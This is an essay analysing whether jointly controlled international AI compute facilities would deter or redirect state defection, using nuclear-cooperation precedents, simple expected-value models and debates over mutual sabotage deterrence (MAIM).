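Critics of a plant in Iran worry that the government could expel the foreign staff and keep the centrifuges. The IAEA's experts calculated that enriching uranium to 3.5 percent takes six-tenths of the work needed to reach weapons grade, and enriching it to 20 percent takes nine-tenths. Starting from uranium already enriched to these levels, a plant could produce enough weapons-grade material for one bomb in as little as a few months. A host that seized a data center late in a training run would have a similar head start.

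The experts also warned that a declared plant can hide a secret one, because it gives the host a reason to buy equipment, train specialists and do research. Foreign colleagues might deter the host by watching it closely, but they could also give it new knowledge. Sealed centrifuges would reduce that danger in a country new to the technology, but Iran already has its own centrifuges, partly because of Khan.

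This leaves a dispute over where to build the plant. A plant abroad would give someone else control of Iran's fuel, as Eurodif did, while a plant in Iran would expose the other members to a seizure like the one at Kaesong. The two sides were still far from agreement in November 2026, when Iran was studying proposals from mediators (The Jerusalem Post's *Iran reviews mediators' proposals on nuclear program's future*) and its security chief repeated that the country would not send its enriched uranium abroad (RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*). The United States and China would face the same choice of location with a single AI site.

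### How far the comparison with AI goes

The earlier facilities most resemble a data center in what a host can do with its territory. The police, soldiers and courts worked for the host at Kaesong and at Eurodif's plant, and they would at a data center too. People also carry knowledge out of AI laboratories, much as Khan carried it out of Almelo.

Even with the stolen drawings, Pakistan had to build a plant to enrich uranium. Its orders, which included electrical equipment and 6,200 steel tubes, gave other governments a chance to notice. A stolen AI model, however, is already a finished product, so the thief can run it on a rack of chips without ordering anything unusual.

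The stakes may also be far higher with AI. Urenco's partners could forgive the Dutch because Pakistan's programme did not threaten their own survival, and South Korea could absorb the loss of $930 million in factories. A state that expected a seized AI facility to give its rival lasting military dominance would find it too dangerous to wait and see. It might break the agreement first to avoid being the victim, which nobody had reason to do at Kaesong. But higher stakes would also justify much stricter precautions than any of the four ventures took; Urenco, for example, let a subcontractor's translator take secret papers home.

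Four cases also cannot show how often joint facilities fail. Only Kaesong ended in a seizure. Even in a random sample, one seizure in four cases would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from less than 1 percent to about 80 percent, at 95 percent confidence. These four are not a random sample, because each is well known for something dramatic that happened to it. The count also depends on what qualifies as a failure. Urenco still operates but lost its most dangerous secret, and Eurodif served France well but gave Iran none of what it had joined to get.

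## Whether joint control removes the incentive to defect or moves it

Joint control makes some kinds of cheating harder, but it can make others more rewarding. A government that shared an AI facility would weigh the benefits of membership against what it could gain by breaking the agreement. Russia faced a similar choice over the space station, and it stayed in the partnership largely because it could not run the station without the Americans.

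### When breaking the agreement pays

A member could defect by seizing the machines on its territory, stealing the weights of a finished model or building its own model in secret. Each of these is a gamble. Say a state values staying in the agreement at *V*, success at *S* and failure at *F*, and expects to succeed with probability *p*. The gamble is worth *pS* + (1 − *p*)*F*, so defection pays when

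*p* > (*V* − *F*) ÷ (*S* − *F*).

If staying in the joint facility is worth 50 to a state, successful defection 100 and failed defection 10, the state gains by defecting once its chance of success exceeds 44 percent (40 ÷ 90). If success is worth 200, the threshold falls to 21 percent, and at 1,000 it falls to 4 percent. Nobody can measure these values for a real government, but whatever they are, raising the value of success lowers the chance of success at which a state gains by defecting.

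A failed attempt to copy the weights leaves a government with 10 instead of 50 only if the other members discover it. A spy may fail without leaving a trace, in which case the spy's government remains a member and keeps its 50. If the others discover one failure in four, a failed attempt is worth 40 on average (0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 50).

| Value of success | Defection pays above this chance if every failure comes to light | If one failure in four comes to light |
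|---|---|---|
| 100 | 44% | 17% |
| 200 | 21% | 6% |
| 1,000 | 4% | 1% |

Nobody can seize a data center unnoticed, so the middle column applies to seizure. Theft and hidden projects are closer to the last column. A government too cautious to send in troops might still try to recruit an engineer.

Governments also act on their own estimates of the odds. Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, explains how two rational governments can disagree about who would win a fight, because each has information it cannot reveal without weakening itself. Before the war of 1904, Russia refused to compromise with Japan because its leaders believed Japan would not dare to attack. Japan's chief of staff put the chance of victory at fifty-fifty if the attack began at once. Japan could not correct the Russian view by explaining its plan, since that might have spoiled it. A state that found a flaw in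 the shared chip locks would face the same problem. It could not mention the flaw in negotiations without losing the advantage, so the other members would go on believing that seizing the facility was hopeless.

Fear of the technology makes defection less attractive. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that an AI strong enough to defeat a superpower's military would also threaten the state that built it, if that state lost control. Suppose success is worth 200 if the state keeps control of the system and −200 if it doesn't, and the chance of losing control is 30 percent. Success is then worth 80 on average, and the threshold for defecting rises from 21 to 57 percent. Two governments facing the same locks and inspectors could therefore behave very differently if only one of them took the danger seriously.

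A leader's interests may also differ from the country's. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) describes how a faction in power may choose a war that leaves the country poorer if winning would help the faction keep power. Advanced AI could make this problem worse. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project points out in an interview (Rodriguez and Cox 2026) that a president could hardly use nuclear weapons to become a dictator at home, whereas superintelligence would be extremely effective in domestic politics. Success might be worth 100 to the country but 1,000 to its president, who would then accept a 4 percent chance of success.

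### Blocking one route at a time

A state that wants to defect will choose the method with the highest expected payoff. In the next table, success is worth 200 and failure 10. Good chip locks cut the chance of a successful seizure from 40 to 10 percent, and good security cuts the chance of a successful theft from 30 to 10 percent. A hidden project has a 15 percent chance of success in every case.

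| Route | Value of the gamble at first | With good chip locks | With locks and well-guarded weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seizure | 86 | 29 | 29 |
| Stolen weights | 67 | 67 | 29 |
| Hidden project | 38.5 | 38.5 | 38.5 |
| Best gamble | 86 | 67 | 38.5 |

With the locks alone, the state switches from seizure to stealing the weights, because theft is still worth more than the 50 it gets by staying. Once the members also secure the weights, staying is worth more than any remaining gamble. Cutting the chance of a seizure from 10 percent to 1 percent would then not change the state's choice, because it already prefers staying to seizure.

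Closing one route to defection may open another. A multinational staff would notice an attempted seizure early, but it would also put foreign engineers close to the model weights. Strict limits on domestic compute would slow a hidden project while putting more chips in the shared facility, where the host state could seize them. A patient state could do both, learning the facility's methods for years before seizing its share of the machines.

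Pooling can also increase the reward for defecting. A facility that holds most of the world's AI compute and its best researchers is worth more to a thief than any one country's laboratory. If success were worth 500 instead of 200, seizure and theft would each be worth 59 even with only a 10 percent chance of working. Both would then be worthwhile again, although the facility would be no easier to attack.

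The reward for defecting also grows as the members add chips. For this reason, both countries would lose their new data centers if Plan A's agreement collapsed, which is one possible penalty for defection. If staying in the agreement is worth 50 to a state, and defecting has a 10 percent chance of a success worth 1,000, then failure must be worth −56 or less for staying to be the better choice. But the penalty deters a state only if it expects the others to impose it, and a state whose defection succeeds may be too powerful to punish.

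### How a shared model could remove the motive

The joint lab that Goldstein and Salib propose would make stealing its best model less valuable, since both governments would always have that model. A successful theft would be worth 50, the same as staying, so the chance of success needed to break even would rise to 100 percent.

Sharing the model could also make war less likely. In Powell's account, a state that expects its rival to become much stronger may prefer to fight while it still has a chance. The rival would like to avoid the war and may offer generous terms, but nobody can force it to honour them once it is stronger. Let *d* be the share of the stakes that a war would destroy, and let Δ be the expected rise in the rival's chance of winning. A patient state prefers to fight now if

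Δ × (1 − *d*) > *d*.

If war would destroy a fifth of what the two sides are fighting over, a rise of more than 25 percentage points is enough. A secret AI breakthrough by one country might cause such a rise within weeks. If both countries received the new model on the same day, the balance between them might hardly change.

Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* that evenly matched states have the most to gain from calling off a race. They imagine a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot. A runner with a 9.5-mile head start might reasonably run, but two runners at the starting line should agree to go home.

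The result in the example depends on how bad it is to lose. If losing is worth −200 instead of 10, and success is worth 200, a state should race only if its chance of winning is above 62.5 percent, so two equal states would both stay out. If success is worth 1,000, the threshold falls to 21 percent and both would race. A government that hopes for permanent dominance may therefore reject a bargain that one mainly worried about survival would welcome.

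Anthropic also regards a neck-and-neck race as destabilising but wants democracies to secure a commanding lead by 2028, through tighter chip controls and measures against distillation. Powell's condition suggests that the most dangerous time would come before the lead was complete, when China could see itself falling behind but could still do something about it. A shared model would avoid that period if both governments accepted it.

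An agreement may be hardest to reach when rivals are very close. *The IAEA Solution* models a pact in which the country behind gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards of being ahead are high, the pact prevents a race only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small. One likely reason is that a country just behind would rather try to overtake the leader, while a leader far ahead has little need to share. The result counts against Goldstein and Salib's view that a closer race always makes a truce more attractive.

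Sharing a model also does not equalise the models that come after it. A host that seized the facility could train the next one alone, and so could a successful hidden project. Goldstein and Salib reply that small leads are worth little. A model 5 percent better than its rival might bring 5 percent more of the world's output, while one 10 percent better might bring 20 percent. A secret project that starts slowly would therefore gain little at first, but a seizure can produce a large lead immediately. In the earlier example with a single American site, it would give the United States 59 times as much compute as China.

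### One model, unequal power

Two countries with the same model may have very different numbers of chips to run it on. In Goldstein and Salib's example, one state has 10,000 times less compute than its rival. They would therefore split inference compute roughly equally.

A much smaller gap would still matter. In the example where the United States keeps 7.5 of the world's 100 units and China keeps 1.5, the United States could run five times as many copies at home. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute makes a burst of AI progress about five times faster, which implies that five times as much would make it about three times faster. Even if both countries started from an identical model, the United States could do about three years of research while China did one.

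An equal split would close that gap and reassure China, but it could make the United States more likely to defect. If the United States has 75 units and China 15, sharing all 90 equally would leave each with 45. China would have three times as much compute as before, and the United States would lose two-fifths of its own. Suppose that loss reduced the value of staying from 50 to 30 for the United States. With success worth 200, its threshold for defection would fall from 21 to 11 percent.

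Each country would also have to check the split continually. The same chips can often run a model or train one, so a country that received half the inference compute could use some of it to develop a successor. The countries could move the inference chips into the joint facility, but then each would depend on its rival's consent to run AI for its own hospitals, companies and public services.

The United States and China might also use the same model differently. The critical review of the AI Futures Project's Plan A lists small drones, machine tools and humanoid robots among the products in which China leads. A model that can design a better drone gives more military power to a country that can build a million of them. The United States leads in launching rockets and making commercial jets, so it might gain more from a model that improves satellites or aircraft.

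*The Manhattan Trap* argues that the country that benefits most from AI short of superintelligence may be the one that spreads it through its economy fastest, whichever country developed it. A joint lab would not stop countries from competing to spread AI faster. It might even help the country with more factories, which would need to spend less on developing its own models.

An advantage that comes from factories would at least grow slowly. Powell describes Fearon's result about states bargaining over territory, where each concession makes the other side stronger. As long as small concessions cause only small changes in power, the states keep bargaining and never fight. A sudden jump in power can lead to war, because the conceding state knows it will soon face a much stronger opponent. Powell finds that if war would destroy a fifth of what is at stake, it takes a jump of at least 25 percentage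 points to make fighting certain.

Members could apply this by moving chips into the facility in small batches and adjusting the shares as each country's power changed. Moving most American chips to a neutral country in one month would create the kind of jump that Powell warns about. With the slow method, though, each state would still have enough compute at home to race during the early years.

### Fear that the other side will move first

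Even a state that wants the agreement to last may defect if it expects its rival to. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than fight a duel. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to shoot.

People who deal with each other repeatedly can often cooperate by punishing whoever cheats. That does not help the gunslingers, because the one who gets shot cannot punish anybody. States sharing a joint facility would have the same problem if the first to seize a decisive model could permanently disarm the others.

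Suppose a hidden project has a 15 percent chance of success, as in the earlier table, and is worth 38.5. A state that trusts its rival stays in the joint facility, because staying is worth 50. But if the state would get nothing once its rival defected first, and it thinks this will happen with probability *r*, staying is worth only 50 × (1 − *r*). It defects once *r* passes 23 percent. The rival knows this, so it has more reason to worry too. This can happen without either government becoming greedier, and both might sincerely describe their secret projects as insurance.

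Fearon also shows how the advantage of moving first narrows the range of deals that can last. Suppose the state that attacks first has a 70 percent chance of winning, and each side would lose the equivalent of a quarter of what is at stake by fighting, whoever wins. Attacking first is then worth 45 percent of the total. A peaceful division must therefore give each side at least 45 percent, so neither can have more than 55.

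Dividing the facility's benefits could be a serious problem for the United States and China. If each contributed 90 percent of its compute, the United States would supply five-sixths of the facility's chips and would probably expect more than 55 percent of the benefits. If each side would lose only 15 percent from conflict, each would need at least 55 percent of the benefits to stay, and no division could satisfy both.

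Expiring locks and sites in several countries help because they reduce the advantage of moving first. If the first mover's chance of winning fell to 55 percent and each side still lost 15 points from conflict, each would need only a 40 percent share. The members could then agree on any split from 40/60 to 60/40.

Fearon doubts that a first-move advantage often starts a war by itself. In July 1914, European leaders strongly believed that attacking first was an advantage, but they had lived in peace with much the same weapons before the crisis. The advantage probably mattered because it left less room to settle other disputes. A joint facility might therefore survive years of mutual suspicion and then fail during a crisis over Taiwan, when each government would have to consider what the other might immediately do with the machines.

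Nuclear powers can usually afford to wait because they could still retaliate after being attacked. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a simple formula for when a nuclear first strike pays. If a strike has probability π of disarming the rival, costs *I*, and brings damage *D* when it fails, the prize must exceed

(*I* + (1 − π) × *D*) ÷ π.

If a strike has a 10 percent chance of success, and the attacker loses 10 by launching it and another 1,000 to retaliation if it fails, the strike is worthwhile only if the prize is above 9,100. Without retaliation, the prize only has to be above 100. The paper argues that a state that lost a race to AGI would have no credible way to retaliate, because the winner would dominate it in every field.

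Joint control could postpone the point at which a member gains by defecting, but not remove it. While the facility is still training a model, the other members can stop renewing the licences, cut the power or destroy the chips. Their ability to retaliate falls as the model nears completion, and it may disappear once a defector can run a model outside the facility that gives it a decisive advantage.

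### Agreeing to race together

Members that felt safe from each other might agree to speed up AI development, and Forethought's larger training runs would speed it up from the start. Training compute is growing about fivefold a year, so a run three times as large puts the project about eight months ahead of the trend, and a run ten times as large puts it about 17 months ahead. A pause of a few months would not offset either lead.

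A pause just before superintelligence may be more useful than an equally long pause years earlier, because researchers would have a more advanced system to study. But the members would have to stop when the expected rewards were largest and they had already spent most of the money.

The members might also ignore much of the danger, since a failure could harm countries with no vote. Suppose the members are the United States and China, which have about a fifth of the world's people. A risky run has a 95 percent chance of bringing them benefits worth 100, and a 5 percent chance of a disaster whose harm falls in proportion to population, 1,000 on them and 4,000 on everyone else. The two countries would expect to gain 45 (95 − 50), while the world as a whole would expect to lose 155 (95 − 250). Both would vote for the run, so requiring unanimity among the members would not prevent it.

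Giving other countries a vote would help only if they had less to gain from a training run than the two powers did. If the two powers offered them a large share of the profits, they might support the run too. Members could instead agree on limits before they knew how valuable a particular run would be, and require a long delay before anyone could relax them. They could still change the limits together, but neither government could do so on impulse.

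### Dominating everyone else

The members could also keep the agreement with each other and use it against other countries. Forethought writes that its plan would let the United States entrench its dominance in AI through a monopoly largely under US control. Other countries would have to give up frontier training or lose all AI-related trade.

Forethought prefers a joint project to an American project without partners. It expects each partner to demand checks on the others, because each would fear losing its own power. It also thinks a coalition of democracies is less likely to turn authoritarian than a single democracy. But those checks protect the members from one another and may do little for a country outside the group. A partnership between the United States and China would also lack the second safeguard, since it would not be a coalition of democracies.

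A reader commenting on the review of Plan A argues, more harshly, that for every plan that spreads the power of AI widely, there is a similar plan that keeps it for the governments and companies in charge. Those in charge would always do better under the second plan, so the reader expects them to choose it. One of the scenario's authors had argued that Plan A reduces this danger by bringing more companies and countries to the frontier and letting the public see how developers train their models. These measures would make it harder for those in charge to agree secretly to keep the power, but would not give the public a way to stop them from doing so openly.

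Excluding other countries would give them new reasons to attack the facility. Suppose an excluded state gets 15 from staying out peacefully, while a member gets 50. If stealing the model is worth 200 when it succeeds and 10 when it fails, the excluded state would attempt it at any chance of success above 2.6 percent. Forethought's benefits for outsiders would make theft less attractive. If they raised the value of staying out to 30, the threshold would rise to 11 percent.

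The countries left out might include nuclear powers such as Russia, which could attack the facility as well as spy on it. A facility that kept peace between the United States and China could therefore become the main target for everyone else. Its members would then have to spend some of their gains on defending it, or share enough of them that other countries preferred to leave it alone.

### Holding states back with threats of sabotage

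States may not need a joint facility if each can stop the others from racing. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, no state would make an aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence, because it would know that its rivals would sabotage the project before it finished.

In the simple model, sabotage reduces the chance that a race will succeed. Suppose a country racing openly would have a 60 percent chance of success without interference. If success is worth 200, its rivals need a 65 percent chance of stopping the project to deter it. If success is worth 1,000, they need a 93 percent chance. If sabotage works only half the time, even an attack that was sure to come would not deter the country in either case.

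Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that the threat of sabotage exists whether or not anyone recommends it, because no superpower would let a rival turn an AI lead into permanent dominance. They think it is better to turn the temptation to sabotage into a stable system of deterrence. Deterrence also requires much less agreement than a joint facility, since neither country has to move its chips abroad, admit foreign staff or accept a veto.

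Both sides need to know when an attack is coming and what would prevent it. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* argues that the red lines are unclear and hard to monitor, and that sabotage might not reliably stop progress. A limit on the number of chips might be too crude, while a limit on what a model can do would depend on tests that experts may dispute. MIRI also thinks enormous stakes and uncertainty about AI would make each government's calculation unstable.

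AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that a rival's progress is harder to see than the plan's supporters allow. If a government cannot tell a routine training run from a bid for superintelligence, it may attack too early or wait too long. A joint facility would help because its mixed crews would know what the shared machines were doing, and expelling the foreign staff would be a much clearer signal than an unusual test result. But the crews would still know nothing about a hidden project elsewhere.

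A country whose compute is growing fast can also replace destroyed chips quickly. If its compute doubles every year, it will add as much in the coming year as it has now. After an attack that destroyed 90 percent of its compute, it would regain its old total in about 11 months, as long as the chip factories kept producing and the money kept coming. An attacker that wanted a longer delay would have to strike the factories or keep attacking new data centers, and either would make a wider war more likely.

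*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) concludes that mutual sabotage could be stable only if each side could see enough of the other's work and had the means to stop it. *Against racing to AGI* warns that better security could make covert sabotage impossible. Governments would then have to rely on the threat of missile strikes, which the paper considers dangerously unstable. A country might even attack while sabotage still worked, because it expected to lose that option soon.

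*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites MIRI's criticism and a RAND working paper on the risks of preventive attack. Neither shows that joint control would be safer. A joint facility also needs to be backed by threats, because its locks would only delay a seizure and its inspectors could not search every building in a country.

Members could use shared locks and mixed crews to protect the main facility, and threats of sabotage to deter seizures and hidden projects. They could agree in advance that locking out foreign staff for more than a few hours counts as a seizure, and decide how they would respond. The agreement would also have to protect a host that locked the doors because of a real fire. Otherwise, members could mistake the lockout for a seizure and start the conflict that the facility was supposed to prevent.
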